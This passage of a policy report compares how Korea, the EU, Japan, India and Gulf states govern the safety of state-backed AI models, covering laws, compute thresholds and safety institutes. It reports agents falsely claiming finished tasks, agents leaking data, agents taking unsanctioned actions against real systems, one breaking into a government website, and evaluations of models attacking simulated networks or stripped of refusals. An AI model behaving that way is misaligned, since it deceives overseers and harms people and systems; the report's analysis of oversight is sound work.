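KT is not in the national contest, but it leads one of the consortia that will run the government's free chatbot service. It hasn't signed the Seoul commitments. Its technical report, *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), describes how it tests for safety. KT uses its own three categories of risk: harmful content, misuse in social and economic settings, and violations of rights or the law. Its testers write prompts based on realistic conversations and check the answers. They also look for excessive refusals and compare the results with those of LG's older EXAONE 3.5 models.

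This work is useful for a service that may reach millions of people, but testing whether a model gives harmful answers doesn't show what it could do if somebody removed its safeguards. The harmful-content category may include questions about weapons or hacking, and a model that refuses them all would pass. Testing for those capabilities matters more for open-weight models, whose refusals anyone can train away. The three categories don't include loss of control.

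### Whether signing helps a company win public compute

In Korea, state support doesn't seem to depend on safety commitments. Naver had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework before the contest for public processors began, but the ministry eliminated it for using borrowed encoders. The three teams that still have public processors have not signed the commitments.

This does not show that signing counts against a company, because Naver's offence was unrelated to safety and the ministry also dropped NC AI and Motif, which had not signed. But signing apparently earned no visible credit. Second Vice Minister Ryu did not mention the commitments when he described the scoring, though the experts may have considered them anyway. The ministry's praise for LG AI Research's risk management suggests that it looked at the team's practices, and a team can have good practices without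 signing.

The other governments seem equally indifferent to safety commitments. India's call for foundation models did not mention the Seoul commitments, and the American rule that exempts G42 from chip licences does not cite G42's safety framework. Bpifrance invested in Mistral again in September 2026, although Mistral had missed its deadline.

Developers seeking public compute therefore gain little from signing safety commitments, and signatories lose little if they fall behind on them. The large American laboratories also face pressure from customers, employees and regulators who pay attention to their frameworks. Upstage and Sarvam probably face much less of this pressure, so it is unclear who would ask them for a framework if their governments don't.

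### When a model behind the frontier needs a framework

These developers can reasonably reply that safety frameworks exist to deal with severe risks from the most capable models, and theirs are not among them. Anyone who wants a model without safeguards can already download a Chinese one that is more capable than anything from Korea, India or the Gulf, so a weaker model adds little danger. Good testing also needs specialists whom a start-up may not be able to hire. This reply is right for most of the speech, translation and industrial models that India and Japan support.

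This argument becomes less convincing as models improve, because a model can be dangerous without being the best. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models but still completed the British and American testers' simulated network attack once. METR also cites OpenAI's assessment that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were close to helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI released that tool in early 2025. If training methods have kept improving at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski cite, matching it by December 2026 would take less than a fifth as much compute. That estimate is for general performance and may not apply to biology, but a developer would have to test its model to find out.

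Comparing a model's risks with those of stronger models also has flaws. Stelling and colleagues warn that if each company measures its risks against its competitors', all of their standards can fall together. And attackers can't always get the strongest models. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so for many people the relevant comparison is with the best model they can obtain. A state-backed model could be more capable than that one and still be well behind Mythos 5.

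Specialised models need a safety framework sooner than general-purpose ones. Naver and LG are building a model for offensive cyber operations, so its rank on a general index hardly matters. *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (The Star, May 2026) reported that Mistral was working on an alternative for banks that couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French lawmakers that having Mythos scan the French military's source code would create an "irreparable dependency". A substitute for Mythos would have to be good at finding vulnerabilities, which is one of the abilities a safety framework should monitor.

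Smaller developers can start without copying Anthropic's procedures. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. It begins with cheap preliminary tests and a threshold for general capability, and has separate measures for models that reach the frontier. A team like Upstage could run the cheap tests on every model and the expensive ones only if the results justified them.

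Safety commitments shouldn't be postponed for too long, because a large public compute allocation can speed up a developer's progress. G42 planned to introduce its safety framework in three phases, the last starting only after a year. The developer chosen for Korea's frontier project could complete a very large training run within months of receiving its processors. If it started introducing a framework only when the processors arrived and followed G42's timetable, it could finish its first frontier-scale model many months before its safeguards were fully in place.

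## What the law requires of state-backed developers

The EU's AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act are the two laws that set safety duties for model developers in these countries. They apply even to companies that have signed no safety commitment, and neither exempts developers that train on public processors. A state-backed developer's duties depend mainly on the size of its model and where it does business.

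Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance and national strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for provisions governing general-purpose AI published by 30 July 2026. They sorted the provisions into four areas, which were assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. They kept 101 documents containing 382 provisions, 85 of which (22 percent) are in binding law.

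A country with many provisions doesn't necessarily have strict rules. Only two of the UAE's 32 provisions are binding, compared with none of Japan's 25, one of India's 20 and eight of Korea's 16. France has no binding rules of its own on general-purpose AI and relies on EU law. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample is currently legally required to report a serious incident.

These counts measure the amount of text, and the four areas come partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU score well. The study leaves out defence and national security. Where it reports finding no provision, that finding is only as reliable as the search. The team used AI to translate the Korean and Arabic texts, and experts checked the results.

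Australia may soon join the EU in regulating frontier AI developers. In November 2026 it announced plans for a law that would require independent evaluation and incident reports from them, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026). OpenAI had told the Australian government that one of the company's agents had broken into a government website, and the government thought OpenAI had disclosed too little.

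### The EU's duties above 10^25 operations

The AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a developer puts on the EU market, wherever the training took place. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 operations. It can then argue, with evidence, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify doing so.

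The developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
- to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office
- to protect the model and the machines that hold it against cyberattack

The Act requires the incident reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty with no fixed period can't be breached at any definite point. That seems too strong, since the AI Office could reasonably treat a month's silence after a serious attack as undue delay. Still, a fixed deadline would be easier to enforce.

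#### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice, which Mistral has signed, describes in detail how to carry out these duties, but it has limited legal force. The Act lets developers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. A developer that follows an EU harmonised standard gets stronger protection because the law presumes it complies. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

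In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which removed the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to the whole industry, on the reasoning that codes "have limited legal effect". A developer that hasn't signed a code must still evaluate its model and report incidents, but it can choose its own methods. The Omnibus also requires some providers of AI systems to report incidents directly to the AI Office instead of to national authorities, with the same deadlines as before.

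A developer that has signed the Code has to report a near miss to the AI Office only if it has reason to think that the event seriously undermines its case for the model's safety. The developer makes that judgement itself, so the office may never hear of a near miss that the developer wrongly dismisses.

#### Enforcement

The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

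Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that the AI Office has too few resources for its mandate, which could leave developers to decide in practice what the Code means. But the office is the only evaluation body in their sample that can act on its findings.

#### Mistral's position

Mistral Large 2 was trained with an estimated 2×10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Because Mistral released it in July 2024, the company has until August 2027 to make it comply, and few customers may still be using it by then. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, had no grace period, so all the duties applied from its release if its training passed the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, but the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should settle the question.

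The next large model will be a clearer case. Mistral's new cluster could reach the threshold in about nine days, so almost any serious training run on it would trigger the duties.

A fine of €15 million would be half a percent of what Mistral raised in September. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be larger only if the company's turnover exceeded €500 million. An order to withdraw a model would probably hurt Mistral more, though people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

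The AI Office's role also keeps enforcement separate from the French state's financial interest in Mistral. France has invested in the company and buys from it, but the AI Office is in Brussels and owns no shares in it. France could still write stricter terms into its own contracts.

#### Exemptions and adapted models

A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Mistral therefore can't avoid testing a large model by releasing it under such a licence.

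The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, which should cover many projects on Jean Zay and the European supercomputers. It also largely exempts research and testing before release. A laboratory that published a model for anyone to use, as the BLOOM researchers did, probably could not rely on the research exemption.

The Act doesn't cover systems that a company supplies exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mistral's agreement with the armed forces doesn't exempt the models it also sells to banks and shipping companies, but Mistral might develop a version for the ministry alone that the AI Office would never see. Other public bodies have no general exemption.

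Adapted models may be the largest gap. Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies another developer's model as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3×10^24. The adaptations in *Thomson* used far less, so someone with a small public compute allocation could remove the safeguards from a model with systemic risk without taking on any of its developer's duties. The original developer would keep those duties but wouldn't control the altered copy.

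### Korea's duties above 10^26 operations

Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. That is accurate only if the EU is excluded, because the EU's duties had already applied for more than five months.

*AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the law firm Shin & Kim, lists three conditions that a system must all meet for the safety duty in Article 32 of the Act to apply. The system's training must have used at least 10^26 operations in total, it must use cutting-edge technology, and it must be likely to have widespread and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

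A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks from development through use. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. Schwab and colleagues note that the Act doesn't name any catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A company could therefore submit a careful assessment that covers discrimination and service failures but neither of these risks.

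| | European Union | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25, a presumption that the developer can contest | 10^26, one of three conditions |
| Risk assessment | Required | Required |
| Tests of the model | Required, including adversarial tests | Not expressly required |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office | Monitor and respond, with no reporting duty in the Act or decree |
| Who receives the results | AI Office | Science minister |
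| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | 30 million won (about $22,000) |

The ministry has been drafting more detailed rules. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft Safety Assurance Notice specifying the systems that require safety measures and the submission of results. A draft notice for operators above the threshold was still out for consultation in the summer of 2026, when Schwab and colleagues wrote that it might close part of the gap in incident reporting.

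#### Whether Korea requires testing

Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but in a later section they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty.

Korea's Act requires companies to assess risks, but it doesn't require certification. In the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the title of Article 32 begins with "Obligation". Under Article 30, companies should try to get certain sensitive systems certified in advance, but they don't have to succeed. A company would struggle to assess a frontier model properly without testing it, but the Act leaves the choice of tests to the company.

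#### Fines and timing

The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, which would rent one contest team's processors for a little over three hours at the ministry's valuation. Shin & Kim lists fines for failing to tell users they are dealing with AI and for failing to appoint a Korean representative, but none specifically for breaching Article 32. The ministry would probably issue a corrective order first and fine a company that ignored it.

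The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until late January 2027. During this period it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* also lists damage to the nation. As the lawyer Lee Geun-woo points out in 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, the duties still apply while the penalties are suspended. A company with a covered model should already be assessing its risks, although checks are unlikely.

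#### Which models qualify

In 2025 the government said no model met the conditions, and it doesn't appear to have named one since. ZDNet Korea's November 2026 summary of the law lists the conditions but mentions no model that meets them.

Lack of compute can't be the whole explanation, since Epoch AI estimates that American models have been passing 10^26 operations since early 2025. The Act applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market, and the best American models clearly use cutting-edge technology. The science ministry could still argue that these models are unlikely to have widespread and serious effects. That would be hard to defend for Mythos 5, since the ministry cites the arrival of Mythos as a reason for building a Korean frontier model.

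No known Korean model comes close to the compute threshold. The government's contest could end without producing a model that Article 32 covers, unless a company adds many processors of its own.

The frontier project is large enough to pass the threshold. The ministry plans to choose the developer in February 2027 at the earliest, just after the minimum grace period ends, so Article 32 could be enforceable by the time the model is finished. The developer might still claim that a model meant to compete with leading Chinese open-weight models isn't cutting-edge. It would make this claim to the ministry that financed it, which would also receive the results of its risk assessment. Korea therefore lacks the separation between investor and regulator that France has through the AI Office.

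#### Smaller models in sensitive uses

A model below the threshold can still come under the Act because of how people use it. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of part of the Act, lists the areas in which a system may count as "high-impact", including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, hiring and lending. A company offering a high-impact system must manage its risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records for five years.

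The high-impact duties would probably apply if the operator of Korea's nuclear power stations, a member of Naver Cloud's consortium, used one of the consortium's cybersecurity models to manage its plants safely. These duties mainly protect the people a system affects in normal use, and they don't require anyone to find out how much the consortium's offensive model would help an attacker who obtained it.

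The Act also exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or security. The consortium plans to test its models in finance and telecommunications as well as defence, so the exemption probably doesn't cover them. A separate version for the armed forces might qualify.

#### Proposed changes

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won and nine others, would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Depending on its final wording, it could cover the offensive cyber model however much compute was used to train it. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.

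The government's priorities are mixed. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued that a country trying to catch up shouldn't slow down just because the leaders might (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). He also said Korea needs brakes that work. A fine of 30 million won is a very weak deterrent for a project of this size.

### Covered in Paris but not in Seoul

A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations can be classed as having systemic risk under EU law without being subject to safety duties under Article 32 in Korea. Much of the public compute available to state-backed developers would produce models in this range. In the table, each developer is assumed to put its model on the EU market and, where the entry is a compute allocation, to use all the processors for one training run.

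| Model or allocation | Training compute (FLOP) | EU presumes systemic risk | Meets Korea's compute condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom's A.X K1 | 2×10^24 | No | No |
| MBZUAI's K2-V2 | 5×10^24 | No | No |
| One Korean contest team, third round | up to 1.2×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Sarvam's six-month allocation | up to 2.6×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Korean frontier project, six months | up to 2.5×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

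If LG AI Research trained a model with 1.2×10^25 operations and sold it in France, it would have to test the model, notify the European Commission and report serious incidents to it, but it would have none of these duties if it sold the model only in Korea.

The two laws also differ in what must be shown once a model passes the threshold. In the EU, the developer has to persuade the Commission that the model is harmless. In Korea, the law applies only if someone also establishes that the technology is cutting-edge and its likely effects serious. Korea's approach exempts large, harmless models but gives companies more room to dispute whether the law applies.

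The EU's lower threshold suits state-backed developers better, since Korea's doesn't cover any model they are known to have trained. It will also cover some models that are well behind the frontier and not especially dangerous, so it is useful that developers can contest the presumption. If someone notices a problem with a distilled or adapted model below the threshold, the Commission can respond by designating it.

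### Japan, India and the Gulf

#### Japan

Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes AI research and use and asks companies to cooperate with the government. It imposes no fines. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rule aimed at general-purpose AI.

Government purchasing rules impose the strictest requirements. A 2026 guideline on generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets covering tests and conformity. Officials verify a system before it is used and again after a major model update. Public bodies must also report AI incidents to another part of the government.

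Japanese guidance can have more force in practice than in law. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a supplier that ignores the purchasing guideline risks losing the sale. But the guideline covers only what the government buys, so Noetra could receive its subsidy from one ministry without having to complete a check sheet for another.

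#### India

India's AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 discuss compliance throughout a system's life and tests of whether people can keep it under control. They also say a person should approve an AI system's critical actions in advance. These would be useful rules for Sarvam's work on the national identity system, but they are only recommendations.

Schwab and colleagues found one binding Indian instrument, the 2026 rules for online intermediaries such as social media platforms. The rules require intermediaries to report certain unlawful material if another law already makes reporting compulsory. An intermediary that fails to act can lose its legal protection for what users post. The rules do not require model developers to test or report on their models.

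India's guidelines propose a national database to which organisations could report AI incidents without fear of a penalty, and a central bank committee recommended a similarly tolerant approach for finance. This may produce more honest reports than the threat of fines would, especially from small start-ups, but a developer can choose to report nothing. India's cyber-emergency agency also asks for notice of some incidents within six hours, including attacks that use AI to exploit a vulnerability, but these reports cover the attack rather than the model's capabilities.

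#### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

Schwab and colleagues found only two binding provisions in the UAE, both in the data-protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own regulations. These provisions set conditions on the commercial use of certain AI systems. The national ethics principles address loss of control unusually directly, stating that AI shouldn't autonomously hurt or deceive people, but they are advisory.

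The central bank has more influence over the companies it licenses. In its 2026 guidance, it asks them to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A bank that ignored this could put its licence at risk, so G42 might have to pass such a review to sell to banks. The review would cover the security of the service, and G42 could train and publish a model without one.

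In June 2026 the UAE set up a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which Schwab and colleagues count among the very few AI bodies with enforcement powers. It could eventually supervise G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, but the UAE does not legally require developers to test their models or report incidents, so the authority has no such rules to enforce.

Saudi Arabia isn't in the study. Its data and AI authority has published ethics principles and guidance on generative AI, but no Saudi law is known to require safety tests of general-purpose models. If HUMAIN uses its new processors to train a much larger successor to ALLaM for the Saudi market, the kingdom will have to write new rules or use its ownership of HUMAIN to require such tests. If HUMAIN offers the model in Europe, the EU's AI Act could impose duties on it before Saudi law does.

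## What safety institutes do with state-backed models

Outside the EU, none of these countries clearly requires developers to let others test their models, so external testing depends largely on safety institutes. Korea, Japan, India and France each have one. They write testing guides, compare methods and examine some models, nearly always after release. No institute is publicly known to have tested a model trained on its own government's compute before the model's release.

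### The international network

A group of governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India isn't a member, although the network held its fifth meeting there in February 2026, alongside India's AI summit.

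The UAE and Saudi Arabia aren't members of the network either. Schwab and colleagues don't name the UAE among the jurisdictions with an evaluation body, and their study leaves out Saudi Arabia. G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and HUMAIN therefore have no home institute in the network that could test their models or bring in other members to help.

In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain also became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name fits the network's work, since members discuss how to test models well and leave each government to decide what to do about the results. Members also have national interests. In February 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published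 a promise to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (CAISI, 2026).

The network has run at least three joint testing exercises. The first was a trial in November 2024, and the second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, and Korea, France and the EU, among others, also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Korean and Telugu. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and automatic graders didn't always agree with human ones. These findings are useful for sovereign programs, many of which focus on local languages, because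 a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Telugu.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), also from the Australian department, lists its subjects as fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The European AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). As in the earlier exercises, the aim was to improve the tests, not to decide whether a particular model was fit for release.

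The network completed its first guide to good practice at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. France's institute added a paper on what to do when time, computing power and staff are short. The paper recommends starting with the decision that a test will inform, then running tests that need few resources to see whether more demanding ones are worthwhile. This is good advice for a small institute, but the most important decision about a state-backed model is whether to release it, and few institutes have any part in that.

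### The four national institutes

#### Korea

The Korean institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public body under the science ministry. It has separate offices for policy, evaluation and research. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks the institute wants to manage nationally, neither of which is named in Korea's AI Basic Act. One is a model that could help somebody obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself.

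Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models. Its work includes cybersecurity, national security and agent behaviour, according to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026). In May 2026 it published a list of the models and test topics, but almost none of the results.

Its first detailed report, a joint project with Singapore's institute, came out the following month. The two institutes tested whether agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. They found that some agents did their tasks well but still handled the data unsafely, and that some claimed to have finished a task without running the tools it required. The report identifies the models only by letter, so a company choosing an agent can't tell which ones to avoid.

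#### Japan

Japan's institute has its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the economy ministry. Japan AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts its staff at about 30 in March 2026, including part-timers, compared with about 200 at the British institute and 60 each at the American one and the European AI Office. Public-sector pay makes recruiting hard. The institute also has to coordinate a dozen ministries and five research bodies with different rules on handling information, which it says slows its work.

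Japan's AI safety institute mainly helps the government develop evaluation methods and standards. It has published guides to evaluation and red teaming, and in September 2025 it released free testing software that companies can adapt. The institute's annual report describes no test of a named Japanese model. The report lists the ability to carry out evaluations in-house as a goal, including tests of how people could misuse frontier AI. The cabinet decided in December 2025 to double the institute's staff immediately, but the institute still had about 30 people three months later.

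#### India and France

The IndiaAI Safety Institute belongs to the same mission that pays for Sarvam's processors. It isn't known to have published a test of any model from the mission.

The French institute, INESIA, brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. The government's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise department steer it. It has contributed to the joint exercises, but the Korean science ministry says France had published no evaluation of a commercial model by August 2026.

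| Institute | Where it sits | Published results for a named domestic model |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Research institute under the science ministry | Kakao's Kanana, December 2025 |
| Japan | Agency of the economy ministry | None in its 2025 annual report |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under MeitY | None known |
| France | Grouping of public bodies, steered by the defence secretariat and economy ministry | None, according to the Korean science ministry |

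In Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), the Korean ministry defended its own record by saying that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada and Australia had published nothing either, and that Britain had published only two joint projects with the United States. The count for Britain is too low, because UK AISI had by then also published its own results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the ministry is probably right that few governments publish results for models made in their own countries.

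### The Kanana test

On 29 December 2025, the Korean science ministry published the results of its first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kanana Essence 1.5 from the internet company Kakao. The institute carried out the evaluation with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks.

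Mistral 0.3 and Llama 3.1 were undemanding comparisons. Mistral 0.3 has about 7 billion parameters and came out in May 2024. Llama 3.1 came out two months later in several sizes, and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, is closest to Kanana's roughly 10 billion. By the time of the test, both were about a year and a half old, and their developers had released newer models. The result shows that Kanana behaved better than small models from an earlier generation, but not how it compared with other models that a Korean company could have chosen in December 2025.

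Safety benchmarks of this kind usually check whether a model gives harmful or biased answers. They are less useful for testing whether a model could help someone attack a network, although a model of Kanana's size probably couldn't help much. The test was mainly useful as practice, since it let the institute try its own tools on a Korean product and publish the results under the company's name.

Kakao also wasn't one of the teams in the state contest for processors, so this was not a test of a model from the compute program. In August 2026 Kakao itself tested two newer Kanana models, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters, three weeks after releasing them. Edaily reports that they scored better overall than Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on a Korean safety benchmark. Kakao had helped to develop that benchmark in a project funded by the science ministry, so outsiders have less reason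 to trust the result, though the company can still learn a lot from it.

### Tests of state-backed models before release

The closest known case is the Korean contest. In November 2026 the Korean institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said the institute had carried out the safety evaluation for the national foundation model project (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다*). He gave no results and didn't say which risks the evaluation covered or whether the teams had already released their models.

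The institute probably did not test models before release, at least in the first round. The ministry said in August that the institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release. Money Today also reports that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the institute to receive a model in advance. The institute may have examined the second-round models after the ministry's statement, or examined only models that were already public.

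It is also unclear whether the evaluation affected the contest, since officials didn't name the institute among the evaluators. No team is known to have lost points, delayed a release or changed a model because of what the institute found.

Searches of Korean websites and news reports, and of the Japanese institute's annual report, found no pre-release test of a state-backed model. The searches didn't cover Indian, French or Gulf sources. Institutes also keep many results private, so any of them may have run tests without publishing them.

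#### Access to unreleased models

Kim considers access the institute's main unsolved problem. Companies don't invite it in just because it wants to test something, he said, and getting models before release will take diplomacy and new rules. The institute took part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly began using particular AI services. These assessments were useful, but they checked services before launch, which is different from checking a model before anyone can download it.

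American companies have been more willing to give access. According to Money Today, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI take part in CAISI's pre-release tests. The British institute also received a new OpenAI model in advance and had it attack a simulated company network, which it took over completely in two of ten attempts. In 2026 the Korean institute signed an agreement with OpenAI, and the science ministry signed others with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These agreements cover shared methods and joint tests in Korean, and none is known to guarantee access before release.

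At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials and companies discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most advanced closed models and exempting open-weight ones. If Korea copied this arrangement, it would exempt the contest models whose weights its government wants published, which are the ones that most need testing before release.

Cost is a smaller obstacle to testing than access. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. Kim expects costs to rise as tests become longer and need more repetitions, and institutes must also pay the experts who design them. Even so, the computing for ten attempts at the simulated attack would cost far less than a training run.

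Very capable models also need a safe place for testing. In ten evaluation runs, the British institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people, according to a July 2026 disclosure cited by Schwab and colleagues. Kim has asked the Korean government for a shared facility cut off from outside networks, where companies could use the institute's equipment and tools. A start-up like Upstage would probably struggle to build its own.

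### Kimi K3 and testing without consent

An institute doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can use. Britain and the United States relied on this when they jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot had launched the model as an online service on 16 July but hadn't yet published its weights. CAISI (2026) mentions no agreement with Moonshot in its account of the results. The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

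The simulated company network they used has about twenty machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, which averaged 11. The two best models had completed the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 did so once.

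Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the test of Chrome vulnerabilities, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, even though it never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution.

CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. The test used a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks may be harder to attack. For the comparison with American models, the testers switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the versions on sale would refuse more often.

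Testing a closed model without the developer's consent works less well when testers want to switch off its safeguards, because they need the developer's help to do so. Once a model's weights are public, testers can run it on their own machines and train away its refusals. The British institute planned to test Kimi K3 further as soon as it could download the weights. Any foreign institute could do the same with an open-weight model from Korea, India, France or the Gulf.

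The results came out a week after Kimi K3 became publicly available, and neither institute had the power to hold back its weights. Moonshot published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Working faster wouldn't have solved this problem, because thorough tests take weeks and an institute that starts testing when the public gets access can't finish beforehand.

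Hospitals and power companies can still use late tests to learn what attackers are now able to do, and governments can use them to learn what to look for in a developer's next model. If a state-backed developer releases a new model every six months, test results for the current one could arrive in time to affect how it trains the next.

### Who can act on the results

Schwab and colleagues found an evaluation body in eleven of their twenty jurisdictions. Only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The other ten are the institutes in the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France. The British institute is probably the most capable of them, but it has no legal mandate, and companies choose which unreleased models to give it.

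Kim similarly says that his institute supplies evidence about a model, and that the company and the government then decide whether to release it or restrict a dangerous feature. An institute can still have influence, because a minister would find it awkward to approve a release after a public warning. That influence depends on publication, and Kim said in June that the Korean institute would publish as much as possible from future tests unless the company refused.

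If INESIA found a serious problem in a Mistral model, it couldn't order a change, but the AI Office could. A similar finding about a model from SK Telecom or Sarvam would instead go to the ministry that supplied the developer's processors.

### When the funder also oversees the tester

The Korean science ministry, which runs the contest and plans to invest in the frontier project, also oversees the research body that houses the safety institute. A bad result for a state-backed model could embarrass the ministry in parliament and, once it has invested, reduce the value of its shares.

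There is no evidence that the ministry has suppressed a result. But people in the industry have attributed the institute's long silence about its 42 tests to a reluctance to reveal how far Korean models, including those in the contest, were behind the big American ones. On the Korea AISI website, the institute lists helping domestic AI companies become more competitive and expand abroad as part of its work. That gives its officials a reason to present Korean models favourably, even without instructions.

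The ministry's attention is also mostly on performance. It is discussing the criteria for the contest's third round with the competing companies, according to 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The official in charge described the basic goal as an excellent AI model. At a government seminar in October, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, argued that Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself and only then consider safeguards in line with global trends. If the other contestants agree with him, they are unlikely to ask for stricter tests.

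The other three countries have a similar problem to varying degrees. In India, MeitY finances Indian models and set up the institute that might test them. Japan's economy ministry subsidises GENIAC and Noetra, and its agency houses the Japanese institute, which also takes direction from the Cabinet Office and several ministries. In France, the economy ministry helps steer INESIA, and the public investment bank owns shares in Mistral. The defence secretariat's role gives INESIA some distance from industrial policy, and the AI Office gives it more.

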